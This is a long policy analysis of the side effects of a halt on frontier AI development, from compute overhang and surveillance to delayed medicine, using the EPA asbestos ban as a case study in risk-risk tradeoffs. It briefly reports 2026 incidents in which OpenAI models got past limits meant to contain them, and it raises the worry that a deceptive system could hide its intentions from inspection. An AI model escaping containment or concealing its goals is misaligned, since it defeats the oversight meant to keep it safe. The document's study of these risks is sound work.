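Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they test it, find what is wrong and try again. Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt this cycle for AI safety. Researchers could test their methods only on existing models, and methods that worked there might fail on the stronger models built after a restart. If developers trusted the methods anyway, the restart could be more dangerous than steady progress, in which researchers use each model to prepare for the next.

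Belrose drew her evidence from the history of AI safety research. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they relied on theory, philosophical argument and a few small experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. That period is only loosely comparable to a halt, because researchers in a halt would still have every model built before it. In 2023, Karnofsky thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models.

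Belrose was less hopeful about what those models could offer because she considered GPT-4 already fairly well aligned. In the incidents behind OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, two of its models got past limits meant to contain them, which suggests that researchers still have plenty to study in current systems. But the incidents also support part of her case, because OpenAI learned of these failures by running new and more capable models.

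The weaknesses that OpenAI's own agents found during its second pause are a small piece of evidence that AI systems can help with safety research, and a halt on training need not stop them from doing so. But engineers can confirm a software flaw fairly easily. It is much harder to check whether a system more intelligent than its developers has the goals they intended, and the exercise shows little about whether AI agents can help with that.

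No one knows how much faster safety research would go with better models. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but that claim doesn't include a number a regulator could use.

Suppose researchers would work three times as fast with the next generation of models as with today's. A halt would then have to last more than three years to produce more safety research than one year with the new models. The halt would also avoid the danger of building those models before the research was done.

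Bostrom expects time for safety research to be most valuable once a developer can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of mental work. He foresees a "safety windfall" at that stage because researchers could examine the actual system and use its abilities in their own work, although the gains would shrink once they had solved the easier problems. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is more valuable in the later stages, partly because more capable AI could help with the research.

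Carlsmith agrees that AI systems should do much of the safety research, since human researchers are too few and too slow, but he argues that the time available still matters. If making the next generation safe takes two years of work by AI systems, a company that allows them two months will fail. Waiting for better tools is also dangerous, because someone has to build the more capable system first. A company that plans to pause late may miss its chance if it misjudges how close it is to the dangerous point.

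This risk depends heavily on what the halt forbids. Belrose thought that safety and capability research were almost inseparable. Training with human feedback, for example, makes models both better behaved and more useful. If she is right, a research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose could accidentally stop much safety work. PauseAI would let regulators approve some training runs so that researchers could learn from larger systems. Belrose expected the approval process to slow safety research substantially, just as she thought the US Food and Drug Administration slows medical research.

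### A failed or badly designed halt

A government might halt AI development before most people see any danger. If nothing dramatic happens, voters may decide the halt was pointless, and politicians may refuse to try again when the danger is closer. Karnofsky feared that if people felt campaigners had "cried wolf", a pause could end and extraordinarily fast progress could result. Bostrom thinks even a failed campaign for a halt could discredit the people who gave the warning. It might also lead AI companies to unite against their critics, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

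Weak rules could also do harm. Karnofsky described regulation so full of loopholes that it worked largely as an honour system. Developers who worried about the risks might drop out while those who worried less raced ahead, and protective measures would fall further behind capabilities. This could happen even if no work moved abroad. Bostrom also warns of "safety theater", in which companies spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers. PauseAI concedes that a political compromise could be worse than no pause.

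Karnofsky gave two examples, both with little confidence. He thought a congressional moratorium on training runs above a set size would probably do good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if enforcement was patchy, chips and algorithms kept improving, and the next party in power was likely to cancel it. Executive measures can be short-lived, as the 2023 Circular A-4 was.

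Events since 2023 give some evidence on voluntary halts. In 2023, Karnofsky saw responsible scaling policies, in which companies say what safeguards they need before building more capable systems, as a way to build agreement on when to pause. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's early policy included a commitment to pause. The company gave up that approach in a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in February.

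In its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful work on safety. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks however that a company that dropped out of the race could probably devote more of its resources to safety research, though it would fall behind the frontier.

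Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, supported the change, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the critic Zvi Mowshowitz. Karnofsky's own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The episode suggests that a company will soon drop a promise to pause if its competitors have made no such promise. It is weaker evidence about a law that binds all of them. OpenAI's pauses show that a company may still stop for a few weeks on its own.

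The worry that a false alarm would make people dismiss later warnings has less support so far. The labs ignored the 2023 open letter and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later many employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". However, an ignored letter places no burden on the public, and people might react differently to a long and expensive halt that seemed to have achieved nothing.

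Waiting for a better moment to halt also carries political risks. PauseAI argues that investment in AI, and the lobbying it pays for, will grow, and that a treaty could take years to come into force. The AI Futures Project thinks early limits would set a precedent and give officials practice. It also warns that a government that plans to wait for a particular level of capability may change its mind, or may not agree that AI has reached that level until it has passed a more dangerous one. Bostrom thinks even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might do some good by attracting money to safety research as a milder alternative.

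The table lists observations that would make each risk look more or less serious. Analysts could make some of these observations during a short or partial pause, and others only after a long halt.

| Risk | Halts most exposed to it | What would confirm it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute overhang | Long international halts that leave chips and algorithms alone | Chip stocks and algorithms keep growing at the old rate, and the first models after a restart are several generations ahead | Chip orders and algorithmic progress fall sharply, or developers restart at the old pace |
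| Displacement | Halts that bind one company or country | Rivals overtake the halted leader while using weaker safeguards | Rivals slow down without the leader's work to copy, or accept similar limits |
| Weaker safety research | Halts that also ban research and experimental training runs | Safety methods that work on one generation of models repeatedly fail on the next | Methods carry over to stronger models, and researchers keep solving important problems with existing ones |
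| Failed or badly designed halt | Early, voluntary or poorly enforced halts | Support for limits drops after an uneventful halt, or only the most careful developers comply | Broader rules follow the halt and survive a change of government |

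## Listing the other risks a halt could create

A halt that prevented an AI catastrophe could still cause other harms. People could die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure, governments could fight over suspected cheating, and officials could abuse the powers they need to enforce the rules. Because these harms differ in kind from an AI catastrophe, they are risk substitutions if they fall on the people the halt protects, and risk transformations if they fall on others.

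### Delayed medical benefits

In his case against long delays, Bostrom uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 62 million a year. He hopes that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If it could, each year of delay would mean the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived long enough to benefit. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in those ten years.

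The deaths due to a halt are only those that AI would have prevented if it had arrived on time. Suppose AI would prevent B(t) deaths in year t without a halt, and a halt delays this schedule by D years. The halt then leads to B(t) − B(t − D) additional deaths in year t. If B(t) levels off at B once the new treatments are in full use, the total over all years is D × B. The percentages that follow are illustrations, not forecasts. If AI would eventually prevent 1 per cent of deaths, or 620,000 a year, a ten-year delay would lead to about 6 million deaths. At 10 per cent, the total would be about 62 million. It would approach 620 million only if AI could prevent nearly every death.

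Many of the deaths would come after the halt ended, because treatments take years to reach patients. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world. If trials are the main bottleneck, a short halt might delay few treatments, because companies could spend the time testing drugs they already found.

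The loss also depends on what the halt still allows. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and exempt safe, specialised systems, which could include medical ones. They still list the loss of useful new capabilities as a drawback of their plan, and Barnett and Scher say the same of slower benefits from AI under the halt they favour. The pacing recommendations that Noahpinion published would require any measure to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI.

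Medicine could also advance without frontier AI, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. An analyst should also multiply the expected medical loss from a halt by the chance that AI development would have gone well, because AI would provide no medical benefit if it killed everyone.

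Old and seriously ill people would bear most of this loss. A sick 80-year-old might not survive a ten-year halt, while a healthy 20-year-old probably would, and might then benefit from safer AI. An AI catastrophe would kill old people too, so for them a halt is partly a risk substitution. But they have fewer years to lose in a catastrophe and less chance of living to see the benefits of waiting. To the extent that they bear the loss to make young people safer, the halt is a risk transformation.

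Poorer people also have more to lose from delay. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years of life is narrower because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that a gap remains. He concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for moving faster. This conclusion depends on new treatments reaching poor countries reasonably soon, which he doesn't show.

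Some people think that life after about seventy adds little to a person's welfare, which would make the loss much smaller. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable largely because of illness and loneliness, which advanced medicine might relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

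### Other catastrophic threats

A halt could leave people exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced. Bostrom suggests that a well-aligned superintelligence could help counter new biological weapons and coordinate efforts to avoid war. Such threats are state risks, meaning risks that build up with the time spent in a given situation.

If the chance of a catastrophe is h each year, the chance of at least one in D years is 1 − (1 − h)^D. With h at 0.1 per cent, the chance over ten years is about 1 per cent. As with deaths from disease, only the part of this risk that AI would have removed counts against the halt. If AI would have halved the annual risk throughout, a ten-year halt adds about half a percentage point. If AI would have halved it only in the last two years, the halt adds about a tenth of a point.

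However, progress in AI could also raise these risks. Bostrom warns that systems approaching AGI could help more people make biological weapons, control vast swarms of drones or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. Scher and colleagues worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and encourage a first strike. They also doubt that defences would always keep up, because some weapons may be much easier to use than to stop.

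The balance depends partly on when a halt begins. A halt that begins before AI can help make such weapons prevents that danger from growing. A later halt leaves the weapons possible and delays the stronger AI that might defend against them, so Bostrom wants any pause at that stage to be short. Scher and colleagues instead want to stop earlier. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what developers train, which would require more intrusive rules.

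If a halt delayed protection against natural pandemics, the added danger would be a risk substitution, because people everywhere would be exposed to it. A lower risk of war over AI would be an ancillary benefit, though its size is open to dispute. The target risk may already include pandemics created with the help of frontier AI, in which case an analyst should not count their prevention twice.

### Conflict over violations

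An international halt would give governments a new reason to accuse each other of cheating. Training runs can be secret, and a government that suspected one might have little time to check before a rival gained an advantage. If it attacked a data centre on a mistaken suspicion, it could start a war. Bostrom also warns that campaigning for a halt could draw attention to the strategic value of AI and intensify the race before any agreement existed.

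Some supporters of a halt accept that enforcing it may require force. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, Aaron Scher of MIRI lists destroying infrastructure among the possible responses to violations. Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort, and they expect that the United States and China could bring nearly every other state into the treaty, which would leave fewer targets. They admit that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and leaving the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

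The researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett of Barnett and Scher), who opposed an indefinite pause in 2023, doubted that states would cooperate for long. Most governments would gain from getting rid of tax havens, but they have failed to do so because a country that undercuts the others attracts their capital. He thought a country could gain far more by breaking an AI halt, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. In his view, a lasting pause would probably require a world government, and creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

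The risk of war without a halt matters just as much to the comparison. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated global halt, but high if the United States races to control AI worldwide or if rival states hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Their low rating assumes that the major powers have agreed to the halt, so it is poor evidence about the risk of war if a halt is imposed on an unwilling power.

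A war over AI would be a risk transformation if it mainly killed people near the data centres. A nuclear war could harm people almost everywhere, including those the halt was meant to protect, so it would be closer to a risk substitution.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Whoever enforces a halt could misuse their power. Matthew Barnett argues that the powers needed for enforcement would grow over time. He noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on hardware made chips about ten times as expensive, continued progress could undo the increase in roughly a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further.

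He used an estimate of the computation in a human brain to suggest that developers could eventually train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. MIRI later proposed the same amount as a ceiling for training runs. As costs fell, many more people could break the rules, and inspectors would have to watch more of them. Inspectors would also have to stop researchers from sharing ideas that governments ordinarily treat as free speech.

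Barnett concluded that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, although he was uncertain about this. He feared that the damage would outlast the halt. To show how long political habits can persist, he pointed out that people in the former East Germany still vote for socialist politicians more often than those in the west. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but did not think the evidence showed that such a catastrophe was coming.

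Zach Stein-Perlman replied that he thought governments and voters would abandon a halt rather than accept totalitarian rule. If so, the main risk is that enforcement fails and development restarts, perhaps suddenly. Barnett answered that totalitarian rule is not a remote possibility, since about 26 per cent of people already live in closed autocracies.

Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than their agreement does. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. A halt would allow time to set up institutions to prevent that, but it would only postpone the problem if they never appeared. In their earlier ratings, Barnett and Scher also gave this argument little support, because they rated the risk of lasting authoritarian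 rule as medium for both a halt and continued private development.

#### How much monitoring a halt needs

Scher and colleagues say that their draft agreement aims to check on researchers by non-invasive means. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban, some of them much more intrusive. They include:

- search warrants approved by an international judge;
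- polygraph tests for researchers and officials;
- sting operations to catch people willing to join secret projects;
- software that lets inspectors monitor employees' work devices;
- inspectors stationed full-time inside companies.

These are options for further study, and he says some may prove undesirable. For example, scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. He also proposes protections, such as letting a researcher's own country oversee an interview.

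The number of people under scrutiny might be fairly small. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, but it could be anywhere from thousands (technical staff at frontier companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers and chip company employees). Making the research illegal would also deter most people. Scher guesses that it could cut the effort put into the research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, although he calls this speculative.

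Small experiments would still be hard to catch. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, so inspectors have a better chance of catching them at that stage. If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors will have to look for software that is easy to copy and may run on home computers. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

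This evidence supports part of Matthew Barnett's argument. Scher and colleagues agree that ordinary computers will eventually become dangerous if algorithms keep improving, and they say monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable. They want to ban research so that such monitoring never becomes necessary. The dispute is largely about whether monitoring tens of thousands of specialists could make it unnecessary to monitor everyone else. The answer matters mainly for a halt of several decades, not one of a few years.

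Other plans would watch machines or companies more than individuals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. AI hardware would report directly to the agency how much computation it performed, and the agency could lower the permitted amount as algorithms improved. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. The AI Futures Project notes that a government couldn't easily use a fixed limit on computing power to punish one company, because the limit would apply to all of them.

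Bostrom warns that a military exemption from a national halt could make it easier for someone to stage a coup with the help of AI. A well-verified global ban could avoid this, but the body enforcing it might acquire too much power. Surveillance would burden researchers first, while people in countries with weak courts would be most exposed to its abuse. These harms are risk transformations, and later generations would bear them too if surveillance became global and permanent.

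### A halt that never ends

Governments might keep a halt in place long after it stopped being worthwhile. In 2023, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He gave the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the one scientists adopted on recombinant DNA research in 1974. A few chosen cases can't show how often each outcome occurs. A ban may also last because people still have good reasons to want it.

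AI has features that could make restarting development after a halt unusually difficult. Barnett worried that a deceptive system might hide its intentions even from close inspection, so developers might never be able to prove it safe. He also expected a growing compute overhang to make restarting look more dangerous the longer a halt lasted.

Bostrom suggests a psychological reason for endless delay. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may stop at the edge and keep putting it off for another minute. Officials could similarly approve of a restart in principle but find each particular date too soon. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may also have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. The strictest global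 halt would therefore shift the least work to other developers but carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

The legal default affects whether a halt is more likely to end too early or last too long. If a halt expires unless legislators renew it, its opponents only have to block the renewal, and political deadlock could end the halt before developers know how to restart safely. If it continues until legislators repeal it, deadlock can keep it in force after the danger has passed, because its supporters only have to block the repeal. A renewal date is no guarantee, as the German moratorium shows, but it forces politicians to defend each extension.

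Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is closer to the second kind. It has no end date, and they suggest that leaders might add progress on unemployment and concentrated power to the safety conditions for lifting it. Each added condition would give someone another reason to prolong the halt. The agreement is less rigid in other ways, since members can withdraw and a small number of governments, starting with the United States and China, could change the rules. Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be and governments could still end the halt early.

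Some proposals call for a temporary halt. *AI 2040* says people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it forever, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Semafor describes the pause it recommends as temporary. But the pause would end on its planned date only if later governments were willing to keep to it.

An unjustified permanent halt would mostly harm future generations, who would miss whatever benefits safe superintelligence could bring. This would be a risk transformation, because the halt would spare people living today some danger from AI but leave their descendants exposed to disease and other threats for longer.

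### Economic loss

A halt would also cost money. Scher and colleagues expect losses for industry and financial markets, and Bostrom warns of a recession that could leave people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over limited resources. The loss could grow large in a long halt because, as Matthew Barnett noted, many economic models imply AI could eventually make people several orders of magnitude richer.

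Supporters reply that a halt need not shut down the industry. Companies could keep earning revenue from existing models, as they would under the temporary pause that the AI Futures Project proposes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want to enjoy the growth. His argument is convincing only to the extent that a halt reduces those risks. Slower automation could also protect some workers' incomes, and Scher and colleagues list lower AI-caused unemployment among the benefits of their plan.

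Lower incomes can shorten lives, as Whipple's estimates suggested, but an analyst has to count those deaths separately from deaths caused by delayed medicine. Suppose a halt delays a cancer drug and also causes layoffs at a chip company. Even if the government fully compensated the workers, patients would still get the drug late, so by Wiener's test any deaths from the delay are a direct countervailing risk. Any deaths caused by the workers' lower incomes belong under economic loss.

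An analyst could still count the same harm twice. A forecast of lost economic output may already include sales of the cancer drug and the extra years that cured patients would have worked. The analyst has to remove this overlap before adding the value of the patients' lives to the forecast.

### Who gains and who loses

Many of these losses fall on people who gain relatively little from the halt, so a worldwide total can hide large differences between groups. The table assumes that a halt reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, except where it covers a halt that only postpones one.

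| Group | What they could gain | What they could lose | Main type of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By age** | | | |
| Old or seriously ill people | Protection for their remaining years | Treatments that come too late for them | Transformation |
| Young, healthy people | Protection for many more years, and safer AI later | Some years of medical progress and higher income | Substitution |
| **By country** | | | |
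| United States | Protection, and less pressure to race | Its lead in AI, and some of the industry's income | Transformation |
| Countries that refuse to join | Protection | Access to chips, trade and possibly peace | Transformation |
| Poorer countries | Protection from a technology that others build | Earlier treatments and growth, where people die younger | Transformation |
| **By generation** | | | |
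| People alive at the restart, if the halt only postpones the danger | More time to prepare | Safety from a catastrophe that earlier people would have faced | Transfer |
| Later generations, if the halt never ends | Protection from frontier AI | The benefits of advanced AI, and perhaps political freedom | Transformation |

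## Checking the list for exaggeration and omission

An analyst who lists every harm anyone has predicted from a halt will include some that would happen anyway and count others twice. The list may also omit real harms and will probably omit most side benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made several such mistakes when it banned asbestos in 1989.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre whose dust causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost every product containing asbestos, in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting (giving less weight to lives saved later), at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Companies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected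 the ban, partly because the EPA had not properly considered what people would use instead of asbestos.

Brakes mattered most because they accounted for more than 100 of the 148 lives. Manufacturers were already building most new cars with safe, asbestos-free brakes. Older cars had brakes that relied on asbestos, and replacement linings made of something else might not stop them as well. A study that the EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers left open whether the substitutes would be safe. The EPA nevertheless did not estimate extra road deaths, and counted on the highway safety agency to regulate the new linings later. The judges thought a ban appeared reasonable for new cars, but not for replacement linings.

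The EPA had also refused to weigh cancers caused by the substitutes themselves. The judges replied that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or a substitute caused it. They did not expect the agency to find and test every possible substitute, but it had to compare the likely ones with asbestos once someone produced credible evidence that they were dangerous. By that standard, a government planning an AI halt would have to assess the side effects for which critics had credible evidence, but not every imaginable one.

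The EPA had also exaggerated the benefits of the ban. It compared the ban with no further action by anyone on asbestos, although the companies argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from brakes by as much as 90 per cent. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the EPA also had to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. It had not tried to show that nothing milder than a ban would work, as this required.

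After this defeat the EPA stopped seeking to ban chemicals under TSCA, according to Rothschild (2024), and people long regarded the law as a dead letter. Having to prove that every milder rule would fail was probably a bigger obstacle than having to compare substitutes. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025).

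In March 2024 the EPA banned several uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use in the United States. In June 2025, under a new administration, it told the Fifth Circuit it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped the plan three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). In November 2026 the court dismissed challenges from industry, labour unions and health groups because none had proved standing to sue. The rule therefore stays in force, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful, as the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* explains.

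The outlook for other chemical bans is less certain. In September the same court threw out a rule on the solvent methylene chloride, finding that the EPA had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence. The National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* calls this the first substantive ruling by a federal court on how the EPA must evaluate and manage chemical risks under the 2016 law.

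### How many tradeoffs are real

The EPA left out harms for which there was credible evidence. Critics of regulation can make the opposite mistake by claiming harms that never happen. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, used research on airbags, pesticides, asbestos brakes and other subjects to check many of the usual examples. They asked whether such cases were a good argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on serious threats before the science is settled.

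For each case, they asked why regulators had acted, how the new risk arose, how regulators could have avoided it, and whether it was a good example of a tradeoff. They judged that only a few of the cases were real tradeoffs. In some, the supposed side effect never occurred. In many, a safer alternative was available when regulators decided. They concluded that worries about tradeoffs were no reason to give up precaution, though regulators should always look for reasonable tradeoffs and try to reduce them.

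The same three researchers had done a similar check a year earlier. In *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), they reviewed 88 cases in which regulators had supposedly acted on a false alarm, and accepted only four as false alarms. A false alarm is a different mistake from a harmful side effect, so the count isn't direct evidence about tradeoffs, but it is a reason to check stories about regulatory failure.

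Graham and Wiener (2008) published a comment on the tradeoff study in the same issue of the *Journal of Risk Research*, and Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*. The number of tradeoffs found depends heavily on what counts as one. Suppose a regulator bans a cleaning solvent and garages switch to another that damages mechanics' nerves, although a harmless water-based cleaner was already on sale. In one sense there was no tradeoff, because nobody had to choose between the two solvents. But the switch still injured the mechanics, and a search for countervailing risks might have prevented it. A study could therefore count few unavoidable tradeoffs even if regulations had led to a lot of harm that could have been prevented.

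Collections of examples can't show how common either mistake is, because people choose the cases to make a point. Wiener's list consists of measures with apparent side effects. Most cases in the European *Late lessons from early warnings* reports, by contrast, are early warnings that governments failed to act on, as Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

An analyst assessing an AI halt should record whether each harm is doubtful, avoidable or built into the measure. If a research ban would accidentally stop safety work, that harm is at least partly avoidable, because the ban's drafters could exempt the work. Some delay to useful new systems is built into any halt that achieves its purpose.

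### The side benefits of a halt

An accurate list of harms still gives a biased answer if nobody lists the side benefits. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz argued that risk-risk analysts had left out these benefits, which consistently skewed their conclusions against regulation. They found side benefits in many fields. American limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Doctors first used aspirin against pain and fever, and later found that it helped prevent heart attacks. Rascoff and Revesz saw no convincing reason to expect helpful side effects to be rarer than harmful ones.

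Rascoff and Revesz thought government procedures made the bias worse. Agencies tended to overlook side effects of both kinds. The White House office that reviewed their rules had a reputation for opposing regulation, and court review also favoured opponents. They wanted agencies to look for ancillary benefits from the start and give them the same attention as countervailing risks.

The 2003 Circular A-4, which OMB issued while John Graham ran its review office, told agencies to look for a rule's side benefits as well as its unintended harms. But writers on an AI halt have mostly described its possible harms in more detail than its side benefits. Three possible side benefits deserve the same scrutiny as the harms.

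The first is less misuse of AI. A halt would keep criminals from getting more capable models for fraud and hacking. They could still use existing models, though, and the people defending against them would also have to do without better tools. The benefit is the harm a halt would prevent minus the harm those tools would have prevented, and it counts only for crimes that the target risk doesn't already cover. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown.

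A halt might also slow the disruption of jobs, a benefit that Scher and colleagues claim for their agreement. Workers would have more time to retrain before stronger models arrived. However, companies could keep finding new uses for the models they already had. The temporary pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would even move computing power from research to customers, which might speed up automation for a while. An analyst also has to assume the same speed of automation when estimating the growth lost to a halt and the jobs it protects.

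A halt would also give institutions time to adapt. Legislators could write liability laws or improve unemployment insurance, for example. If they used the time to prevent an AI catastrophe, that benefit would already be part of the reduction in the target risk. They might also not use the time at all. Congress, for example, took 25 years after the asbestos ruling to change the law.

The EPA relied on a similar hope when it banned asbestos products that had no substitute yet, arguing that the ban would lead companies to invent one. The Fifth Circuit agreed that bans can encourage invention, but it wanted a stronger case before the agency relied on that. A claim that a halt will produce better institutions needs the same kind of support. An analyst who lists compute overhang because its mechanism is plausible should list these benefits too, but with no more confidence than the evidence supports.

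### Tests for each entry

**The list should count only the change in risk that the halt causes.** Police in California chased suspects 8,074 times in 1994, and 39 people died in the resulting collisions, according to a newspaper editorial that Wiener cites. To find the risk that chasing created, an analyst would have to subtract any deaths that the same drivers would have caused if the police had let them go.

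The judges in the asbestos case overlooked this point themselves. The EPA expected its ban on asbestos-cement water pipe to save three or four lives over 13 years. The judges contrasted this with an estimate that factories making PVC, the most likely substitute, could cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. But PVC has many other uses, so only the deaths from making the extra pipe would count against the ban.

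Writing out each step between a rule and a claimed harm lets critics find the weakest one. Rascoff and Revesz sort side effects by how directly they follow from a rule. The link is usually strong when the rule itself causes the harm, and weaker when the harm depends on what people do next, such as taking less care because they feel protected. If a harm requires four steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. The claimed benefits of a halt, including preventing a catastrophe, need the same treatment.

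**Both sides need the same standard of evidence.** In some calculations, the EPA discounted the future costs of its ban but not the future lives it would save. The judges insisted on treating both alike. They also objected to the EPA's 13-year time limit. The EPA called any lives saved after that "unquantified benefits" and used them to justify spending $43 million to $76 million for each life saved by the pipe ban. The court allowed such benefits to tip a close case, but not as a "trump card".

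A lack of studies isn't evidence of safety, either. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, note that researchers have studied the substitutes for suspected endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones) much less than the chemicals themselves. Similarly, a halt that nobody has tried or an AI system that nobody has built can look safe because there are few studies of it.

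A list of risks overstates the total if it counts one danger twice or gives full weight to outcomes that can't both happen. The EPA counted workers' high exposure to brake dust twice, first to calculate the expected deaths and then as a further reason for the ban. On a list of risks from a halt, sudden progress after a political collapse can appear both as compute overhang and as a result of a failed halt, but it is one danger. A halt also can't both collapse after five years and last forever, so an analyst shouldn't give both outcomes full weight.

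**It helps to ask who benefits from a claim.** The American company Olin made some of its chlorine with asbestos diaphragms. In 2022 its then chief executive, Scott Sutton, warned the EPA that a ban would worsen a chlorine shortage, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*. Water companies need chlorine products, so a shortage could affect public health. Olin also had money at stake, which is a good reason to check its claim against independent supply figures, but not to dismiss it.

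Evidence deserves more trust when it goes against the interests of whoever provides it. The brake study was awkward for the EPA, which had paid for it. PauseAI likewise has no obvious reason to exaggerate when it concedes that a national pause could backfire.

Esty reports a related complaint from the legal scholar Donald Hornstein, who argued that technical analysis favours groups that can afford scientists and lawyers. Esty thought open analysis with clear rules was still harder to manipulate than decisions made without analysis.

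**Under Wiener's rule, analysis should stop when its burdens would outweigh the harm from the mistakes it would prevent.** Suppose officials have a 20 per cent chance of choosing the worse of two options, and that mistake would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 200 lives. A year-long study that halved the chance of a mistake would save 100 lives on average. The study is worth doing if the year's delay would cause 30 deaths, but not if it would cause 150. A study that could not change the decision is not worth any delay.

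Opponents of a measure can use demands for analysis to block it. Esty describes a Republican plan from the 1990s that would have required an analysis covering 23 criteria for every rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. Long study doesn't guarantee a sound rule. The EPA spent about ten years on its asbestos ban and another ten on methylene chloride, and lost both in court. With AI, waiting for more evidence favours whatever is already happening, which is continued development today but would be the halt once one had begun.

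### Two entries put to the test

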